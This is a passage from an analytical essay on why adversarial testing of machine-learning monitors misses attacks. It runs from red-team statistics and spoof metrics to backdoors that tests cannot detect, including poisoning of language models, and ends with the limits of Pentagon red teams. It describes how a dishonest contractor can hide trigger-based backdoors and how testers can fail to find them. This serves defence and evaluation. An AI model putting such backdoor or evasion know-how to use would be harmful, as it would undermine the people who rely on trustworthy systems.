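The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that p is no more than about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of attacks gives a good approximation of this upper limit. The true value may be much lower, or even zero, but the tester can't establish that from 300 attempts.

A limit of 1 per cent may sound reassuring, but a persistent attacker gets more than one try. If p is at the limit, 100 independent tries will succeed at least once with a probability of

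1 − (1 − 0.0099)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The tester would need to run about 5,840 attacks without a success to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is no more than 5 per cent.

Both calculations apply only to attacks like those the tester sampled. All 300 falsifications changed a single reading. The report of 4, 2 and 6 changes two, so neither calculation covers it. Testing more one-meter attacks could lower the limit but would not change that.

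The attacks must also be independent. Suppose a red team made its 300 attempts with ten tools, 30 attempts each, and each tool either always works on this monitor or never does. The team has then run only ten independent tests. If none of the ten tools works, the upper limit on the chance that another tool of the same sort would work is 26 per cent.

The second calculation also fails if the attacker learns between tries. If exactly one of 100 possible falsifications would work, an attacker who picks at random each time, ignoring past failures, has a 63 per cent chance of finding it in 100 tries. An attacker who rules out each failure is certain to find it. If each failure also reveals whether the working value is higher or lower, seven tries are enough. The defender may learn too, and shut the attacker out after the second alarm, so that the attacker never gets 100 tries. A test of separate,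 fixed attacks does not measure how either side learns.

### A separate error rate for each type of fake

Testers of fingerprint readers and face-recognition systems also have to deal with different kinds of attack. An impostor might hold up a photograph, play a video or wear a mask, and a system that rejects every photograph may accept most masks. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), an international standard known as 30107-3, sets out how to test systems against such fakes and report the results. Testers calculate its main score, the share of fakes that the system wrongly classifies as genuine, separately for each type of fake.

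Suppose a laboratory tests a face-recognition system with three types of fake.

| Type of fake | Attempts | Accepted as genuine | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Video | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Mask | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| All types together | 1,110 | 12 | 1.1% |

The combined rate of 1.1 per cent is low mostly because photographs are cheap to print, so the test included far more of them than masks. An impostor who learns that masks work will use one, so the 40 per cent success rate for masks matters more, although it is very uncertain because it comes from only ten masks.

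Spoofing tests could report results in the same way, with separate rows for shifts to a single meter, replayed recordings and falsifications that fit H. The 300 failed attacks would then fill one row and leave the others empty. According to a distributor's summary, the standard recommends repeated rounds of testing to find out which fakes are effective, which makes the testing less static and somewhat closer to an adaptive attack.

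The table can't include types of fake that nobody has thought of, and the standard excludes any assessment of the whole system's security. The standard's 2023 edition also gives weight to a score that adds the rate at which the system accepts spoofs to the rate at which it rejects genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*. This stops a manufacturer from getting a good result by rejecting almost everyone. But a system that accepts 1 per cent of spoofs and rejects 9 per cent of genuine users gets the same score as one with those figures reversed, even though a bank would want the first and a theme park the second.

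### Points for the attacker's effort

An attack's success rate doesn't measure how much the attack costs. A system can be worth having even if an attack on it works, provided the attack costs more than most adversaries can afford. In 2006, spammers began putting their messages into images to get past filters that read only text. Biggio and colleagues describe how filter designers responded with software that could recognise such images. The volume of image spam later fell. The new filters may have contributed, and so may the expense of images, which had always cost more than text to produce and send.

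The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, has a way of rating it. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the handbook for evaluators, lists five factors:

- the time an attacker needs to find a weakness and exploit it
- general technical expertise
- knowledge of the particular product
- the window of opportunity, meaning how much access the attack requires and for how long
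- equipment

Evaluators score each factor and use the total to decide whether an attack requires basic, enhanced-basic, moderate, high or beyond-high potential. The certificate supports a claim that the evaluators found no way for an attacker below a certain level to break the product.

Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and devices, give the points for four of the factors. Time adds from 1 point for less than a week to 19 for more than six months. Expertise adds up to 8 points, knowledge of the product up to 11, and a difficult window of opportunity 10.

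Suppose an attacker wants to report 4, 2 and 6 to the control room. Someone with the grid's most closely guarded drawings could prepare the attack in a few days without special expertise. If access to the meters is easy enough to score 0, the attack scores 12 points before equipment, with 11 for the drawings and 1 for the time. An attacker without the drawings might have to record readings for more than six months, which scores 19 points for the time and 10 for the prolonged access. Under the handbook, evaluators use the lower-scoring route, so the attack scores 12. If the drawings leak, it scores 1. An operator who sees only the total would not know that 11 of the 12 points depend on the drawings staying secret.

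The total can also hide the difference between discovering an attack and repeating it. For smartcards, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) has evaluators rate the two phases separately and add the scores. On the scale in GlobalPlatform's slides, an attack whose discovery takes several experts, more than four months and the most sensitive information scores 22 on those three factors. If the discoverers publish a script that an amateur can run in an afternoon, repeating the attack scores 3. The total is 25, but later attackers need only the effort scored as 3. Anyone assessing a GPS spoofer or a tool for altering meter readings should therefore look at the score for repeating the attack on its own.

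The handbook states that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. It also notes that, except in extreme cases, an attacker's motivation is a poor guide to how likely an attack is, so a high score for effort does not mean an attack is unlikely. Ratings also go out of date, because a much less skilled attacker may now be able to break a product certified before AI agents could do expert work. When a certified product becomes part of a larger one, the handbook tells evaluators to reconsider a known weakness if new technology has made it significantly easier to exploit.

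### One number for the whole risk

Some methods combine effort, success and harm into a single score. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, present one for people who know their own system but are not experts in attacks on machine learning. The owner chooses a likely attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers a questionnaire about what that attacker could reach and how much harm each kind of failure would do. Software then estimates how often each attack works from a database of published experiments. For an attack that is only possible digitally, the score is

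risk = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact

with each of the three factors on a scale from 0 to 1. Physical attacks have their own feasibility and success rate, and the method combines the two routes if both are open.

The researchers tried FRAME on six working systems, including a malware filter for email and a model that ranks product reviews. For the review model, FRAME ranked the threat of manipulated reviews well above that of attacks that only slow the system down, and the system's owners agreed. Three experts rated the rankings' accuracy nine out of ten on average. However, they saw FRAME's results before judging them, and the owners were asked only whether they agreed with the top threats. Nobody produced a ranking independently or compared the scores with real attacks.

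A ranking like this can help an operator decide what to test first. The score is a less useful measure of risk, because very different attacks can have the same score.

| Attack | Feasibility | Success rate | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider falsifies two meters | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Outsider replays old readings | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Better vetting of staff might deal with the first attack, and time-stamped messages with the second. The score of 1.8 doesn't show that the two attacks may need different defenses. It also gives equal weight to a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance, but the operator should decide how much each matters.

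FRAME's way of scaling feasibility also makes an attack's risk score depend on which other attacks are on the list. It takes the logarithm of each attack's feasibility and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. Suppose three attacks have raw values of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. If we ignore the tiny constant that the method adds to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, their scaled values are 1, 0.5 and 0. If the owner removes the third attack from the list, the second becomes the least feasible and drops from 0.5 to 0. Its risk score also falls to zero, although the attack is as dangerous as before.

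The method for updating a score after a defence is installed is also doubtful. Shapira and colleagues multiply the old score by the attack's success rate against the improved model. The old score already includes a success rate, so this counts success twice. If an attack worked half the time before the change and still works half the time afterwards, its score falls by half even though the defence has achieved nothing. The printed formula for impact is also wrong, because it gives a lower result for more severe harm, while Shapira and colleagues write that the result should be higher.

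A language model extracted the success rates from published papers, and when the researchers checked 50 of the records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8. The papers also differ in how many attempts they allow and how they define success, so averaging their results mixes quantities that Chouldechova and colleagues would keep separate. Scores such as 5.984 are much more precise than this evidence justifies.

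The experts who reviewed FRAME suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, because a monitored system might catch an attacker who sends many. Without that question, a falsification that works on the first attempt can get the same score as one that needs a thousand attempts and triggers an alarm on most of them.

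## What tests show when the attacker knows more than the tester

A tester who has full knowledge of the system, as Carlini et al. recommend in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, can still know less than the attacker about the attack. That knowledge doesn't include what equipment the attacker has built, which employee they have bribed, or what they have learned from watching the network for a year.

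### What each side knows

The attacker's advantage can come from several sources, which the table applies to the three-meter network.

| Source | What the attacker may have |
|---|---|
| Secret equipment | A transmitter that shifts a meter's reading from outside the fence |
| Captured hardware | A meter of the same model to take apart and practise on |
| An insider | The date of the next change to H, or access to the stored copy |
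| Supply-chain access | A hidden instruction in the software before delivery |
| Long observation | Months of readings, and a record of how staff respond to alarms |
| Choice of timing | The freedom to wait for a storm, a holiday or a broken meter |

Testers have advantages too. They can work with the model's parameters, make as many attempts as they like and set off alarms without risking arrest. They also have the true labels, so a tester who reports 4, 2 and 6 knows that x1 is really 3 and can measure the error. A real attacker may never learn whether the estimate changed or whether the operator acted on it.

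These advantages help the tester find the most damaging attack of a known kind. With H, the tester can calculate in a minute what an outsider might need months of recordings to work out. But H does not help the tester invent the transmitter. The test can therefore overestimate what the attacker knows about the model and underestimate what the attacker can do to the meters.

### Two systems with the same test results

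Let A be the set of attacks available to the attacker, and T the subset of A that the tester can generate. Suppose two systems, f and g, respond identically to genuine data and to every attack in T, but f resists every attack outside T and g fails under all of them.

The tester starts with the same test on both systems, f and g, and gets the same result. Even if each result determines the next test, the two records stay identical however long the tester continues, so any rule for turning a record into a verdict must treat f and g alike. If the rule passes a system with this record with probability p, it wrongly passes g with probability p and wrongly rejects f with probability 1 − p, so at least one of those error rates is 50 per cent or more.

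To do better, the tester needs a further assumption that connects the untested attacks with the tested ones. Sometimes an assumption of this kind is very powerful. If the tester knows that the three-meter software calculates x1 with a fixed linear formula, three tests are enough to predict every estimate it will ever produce. Setting each reading in turn to 1 and the others to 0 gives 2/3, −1/3 and 1/3. The formula must therefore be

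x̂1 = (2z1 − z2 + z3) / 3

and the tester can work out that the report of 8, 2 and 10 would produce an estimate of 8 without trying it. If the software might do something else on certain inputs, three tests prove very little, and so do three million.

Suppose a dishonest contractor wrote the software, and each meter reports six decimal places. The program uses the correct formula unless the last four digits of all three readings match twelve secret digits. If they match, it reports that x1 is 3 and silences the alarm, whatever the readings are. An attacker can hide an overload by changing each reading by less than a hundredth of a unit.

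A random set of readings has a one-in-a-trillion chance of containing the trigger, so a billion random tests would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. If none found it, the bound from the previous section would correctly put the success rate of random attacks below about three in a billion, but the contractor's accomplice would still succeed every time.

The argument about f and g applies to tests that examine only a system's responses. Someone who read this program would find the twelve digits and know that something was wrong. A trained network has no line of code that lists its triggers, and a contractor may be able to hide a trigger even from a tester who has the whole model.

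### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved two results about a model trained by a dishonest contractor. In both, anyone with the contractor's secret key can get the output they want by slightly changing an input. In their example, the contractor trains a bank's loan classifier and could sell applicants a small change to the requested amount that guarantees approval.

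The first result applies to any model, but it assumes the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. No efficient tester of this kind can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size. The proof assumes there are secure digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. The proof also shows that someone who has seen many working triggers still can't make a new one, so catching one attack doesn't help a defender produce the next.

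The second result is that even a tester who also has the complete model and its training data can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. The proof covers only random Fourier features and a type of neural network with a single hidden layer, both of which build a model's features from random numbers. The contractor follows the training procedure and tampers only with those numbers. For random Fourier features, the proof assumes that no efficient program can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the neural network, it relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph.

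Together, these results rule out a general promise that enough testing or access will reveal whatever an untrusted supplier has hidden. Neither shows that anybody has planted such a backdoor in a working monitor, and the second doesn't extend to the large networks that most developers now train by other methods. Goldwasser and her co-authors also conclude that if a contractor can hide a backdoor in a training method that normally produces perfectly robust classifiers, a classifier with a harmful input close to every honest one would look the same as a robust one.

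The 2022 paper also describes defenses that don't require the buyer to detect the backdoor. The buyer could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the contractor ran the agreed program, but this works only if the buyer is paying for computing power and not for expertise. Training the model a little further may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a trigger if the buyer knows how large a change the trigger requires, but a contractor who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it.

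### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that in some cases a buyer can remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The paper adapts a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds and subtracts gives the wrong answer for a random 15 per cent of inputs, and someone wants to know 7 + 5. They pick a random number, such as 3, and ask for 7 + 3 and 5 − 3 instead. They then ask the program to add the two answers, 10 and 2.

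All three answers are right with a probability of 0.85³, or about 61 per cent, which is worse than asking once. But the errors no longer depend on the original question, so repeating the process with new random numbers helps. If the user does this 101 times and takes the most common answer, that answer will be wrong about 1 per cent of the time, even if the program always gets 7 + 5 wrong.

A simplified example with meters works similarly. Suppose a purchased model should calculate 2·x1 + x2, but its maker has rigged it to return 4 instead of 8 when the readings are 3 and 2. The operator picks another ordinary pair of readings, 5 and 4, and the midpoint of the two pairs, 4 and 3. The correct outputs are 14 and 11. Because the rule is linear, the answer for 3 and 2 must be 2 × 11 − 14 = 8, which the operator can work out without giving the model the input that triggers the backdoor.

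Randomized smoothing also queries the model several times, but always close to the original input. A dishonest contractor can corrupt the model's outputs throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and their co-authors instead spread the queries across the range of ordinary data, where an accurate model must usually be right.

Their proofs make an assumption about the world rather than about the contractor. They assume that the correct answers approximately follow a simple rule, such as a linear formula, a polynomial or, for yes-or-no data, a shallow decision tree. Grid readings may satisfy this, but the rule that connects a drone image with the correct label is far more complicated. The method is also worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model. It corrects the model but not the data, so if an attacker reports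 4, 2 and 6, even a perfectly clean model will still estimate x1 as 4.

An outsider who can only poison the training data has less power than a contractor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker relies on training to teach the model which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can therefore run the same training and obtain a working copy of the trigger rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it by poisoning the data.

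Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two trigger rules of the same form. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The result doesn't cover a contractor who writes the backdoor into the parameters or tampers with the random numbers. It also assumes the defender already has labelled triggers. Kaneko expects these to come from red teams or from analysing past incidents, so a defender may have none before the first attack. The theorem is about reconstructing a known backdoor's rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

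### Which gap each remedy narrows

| Remedy | Gap it narrows | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Full access for testers | Ignorance of the system | The attacker's equipment and contacts |
| Independent teams | The developers' blind spots and their interest in a good result | Blind spots that all testers share |
| Bounties | The small number of methods one team will try | Attackers who gain more by keeping a flaw secret |
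| Withheld test data | Developers' ability to prepare for the test | Attacks missing from the withheld data too |
| Intelligence on adversaries | Ignorance of their equipment | Whatever they have kept hidden |
| Planted flaws | Ignorance of how much the red team misses | Flaws unlike the planted ones |

Some of these remedies make a test harder to game without making it broader. Withheld data, which the Defense Department's manual already requires for operational tests, stops developers from tuning a model to the test data. But if the withheld set contains the same kinds of attack as the public one, T does not grow.

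Independent teams and bounties can enlarge T, because different people try different things. A bounty is easier to offer for software than for a control room, where an operator can't invite strangers to falsify live readings. The operator could give them a copy of the monitor instead, but this would also reveal it to anyone who pretends to be interested in the bounty. A government that has spent years building a spoofer is also unlikely to take part.

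Intelligence about an adversary's methods helps only if the people running the test are allowed to see it.

### Estimating what a red team missed

Planted flaws let a tester estimate how many real ones the red team has overlooked. Suppose engineers secretly add ten flaws to a copy of a system, such as an unprotected meter or a disabled check. The red team finds eight of them, along with 12 flaws that nobody planted. If the team finds real flaws as easily as planted ones, it has found about 80 per cent of the real flaws too. The estimated total is

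12 × 10/8 = 15

so about three real flaws remain.

This estimate is rough because it relies on only ten planted flaws. Finding eight of the ten is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true detection rate between 44 and 97 per cent. Twelve discoveries could therefore mean a total of 12 to 27 flaws, and this range doesn't account for chance variation in the number discovered.

More planted flaws would narrow that range, but they wouldn't help if the adversary's flaws are harder to find than the planted ones. Suppose the system has 30 flaws. The team finds 80 per cent of the 14 ordinary ones, but only 5 per cent of the other 16, which depend on techniques the team barely knows. On average, it will find 11.2 ordinary flaws and 0.8 difficult ones.

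| | All flaws ordinary | Some flaws difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Real flaws found | 12 | 12 |
| Estimated total | 15 | 15 |
| True total | 15 | 30 |
| Flaws still hidden | 3 | 18 |

The tester sees the same figures in both cases. Planting harder flaws does not reliably solve this. If the team has only a 5 per cent chance of finding each of ten planted flaws, it will find none about 60 per cent of the time, and the formula then gives no estimate. The engineers also have to know what a difficult flaw looks like before they can plant one, which brings back the original problem.

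A planted-flaw exercise is still useful for judging the team. If the team finds only three of ten ordinary flaws, a clean report from it is weak evidence that a system is sound. A high score should give the operator confidence that the team can find flaws of the planted kinds.

### How closely Pentagon red teams resemble state attackers

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of major US weapons and pays for red teams to attack military networks during exercises. DOT&E's chapter on the 2023 fiscal year, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, describes those teams as under-staffed and under-resourced. They had lost many experienced members over several years, partly to better-paid private jobs, and the office expected replacing that experience to take many years.

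Assessment teams also couldn't fully reproduce the threat from advanced adversaries, because much of the intelligence about them was too highly classified. As a result, network defenders couldn't practise against the most realistic attacks.

Time also limited the testers, because an ordinary exercise or test lasts one or two weeks, while a foreign intelligence service can watch a network for years. DOT&E therefore runs some longer operations, including one in 2023 in which three red teams worked for about six months. The office found that longer operations reveal subtler and more widespread weaknesses. Suppose, for example, that an attack becomes possible only when a contractor leaves a cabinet open, which happens at random about once every 60 days. A two-week test has a 21 per cent chance of including such a day, compared with 95 per cent for a six-month operation.

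Despite these limits, the red teams generally succeeded once they got past a network's outer defences. They also critically disrupted missions with relatively simple attacks carried by radio signals. Their limits matter most when a team fails, because a stronger attacker might succeed.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes similar gaps two years later. The office wanted more trained red-team members with more expertise in AI and in systems that exchange data by radio, and more transmitters that imitate enemy radars and GPS jammers. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies. In some tests, parts of the network were off-limits to the testers, a restriction that a real attacker would have no reason to follow.

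DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 system evaluations that year, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, much like the previous nine years. These figures cover all kinds of operational and live-fire testing, so they don't measure readiness for spoofing. Work on attacking AI was still at an early stage. One of the cyber programme's 17 special assessments concerned AI and machine learning, though the office also held three working groups on methods and tools for such tests.

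### Fewer staff and less public information

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. A June 2026 GAO review lists the authorised civilian positions before and after. The table combines GAO's figures for the four groups that oversee air, naval, land and space programmes.

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
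|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian positions | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Four weapons groups | 62 | 17 | 28 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Other figures suggest a larger cut. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross say, citing the same review, that authorised positions fell from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a loss of nearly 100 positions. The two counts may cover different positions.

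By January 2026 the cyber programme had recovered nearly all its positions, while the weapons groups had fewer than half of theirs. Neither figure includes the red-team members, who work for other organisations. DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes to 173. The office attributes this to a review in which it merged some entries and removed others.

According to GAO, the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Remaining staff took on more programmes, including some outside their expertise. They lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They also lost secure offices, which made classified work harder to oversee. This matters for spoofing because details of an adversary's equipment are usually classified.

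Staff whose office had shrunk told GAO that the cuts made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Their warning doesn't measure how many flaws they had missed. Hegseth's memorandum forecast savings of more than $300 million a year. Warren and Norcross complained that, as of May 2026, the department hadn't produced any analysis to justify the reorganisation.

Outsiders lost easy access to the results on 30 July 2026, when DOT&E removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO, a government watchdog group. The department called the removal "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". A defence official told Responsible Statecraft that the office had moved the reports to a secure site so that only authorised personnel could read them. The site requires a military access card.

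The security argument has some force, because a report that lists which weapons failed, which networks testers couldn't test and which threats they couldn't imitate would help an adversary choose an attack. But Warren and Norcross point out that the reports were already unclassified, and that the law requires a version of each report that can be distributed without restrictions. POGO cites a second law that requires the department to post such reports on a public website.

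The removal also did little to keep the old reports secret. POGO found on 17 August that the files were still on the department's website for anyone who had the address, and it has published its own archive. Any foreign intelligence service that wanted the earlier reports has had years to copy them. Restricting future reports could keep useful information from attackers, but it would also keep it from independent testers and most of the public, who have fewer other ways than attackers do to find out what a test left out.

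### When an attack looks like a malfunction

Defenders could learn from real attacks about methods that no tester had thought of, provided they recognise them as attacks. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British Foreign Office, examined five scenarios in which adversaries attacked AI in military systems or critical infrastructure. It concluded that an attack can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure of a fragile model, and that this ambiguity could lead governments to misjudge each other. Because the scenarios were imagined, the study can't show how often this happens.

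The report of 4, 2 and 5, for example, looks exactly like a fault in the first meter, so an engineer may replace the meter and close the case. People can also mistake an ordinary error for an attack. When the chatbot misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo, a commander who suspected deception might have blamed China.

RAND recommends that governments review significant incidents and share information with allies. Reviews would help, but reviewers would make mistakes. Suppose faults cause 20 wrong estimates a year and attacks cause one. Suppose also that reviewers correctly identify 80 per cent of attacks but mistake 10 per cent of faults for attacks. They would record an average of 2.8 attacks a year, of which only 0.8 would be real. If a tester based new tests on these records, more than two-thirds of the tests would copy faults. The labelled examples that Kaneko's defender needs would contain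 the same errors.

Sharing reports can reveal a pattern that one operator would miss. Suppose ten operators each see a certain fault about once a year. If the faults are unrelated, three or more will see it in the same week less than once in a thousand weeks, so a cluster deserves investigation. The cause might still be a defective batch of meters from a shared supplier.

Neither reviews nor sharing will help with an attack that nobody notices, such as the report of 4, 2 and 6. An adversary with a very good method also has a reason to save it for a crisis, because using it in peacetime would give defenders time to study it. The first field evidence of the method may therefore come during that crisis.
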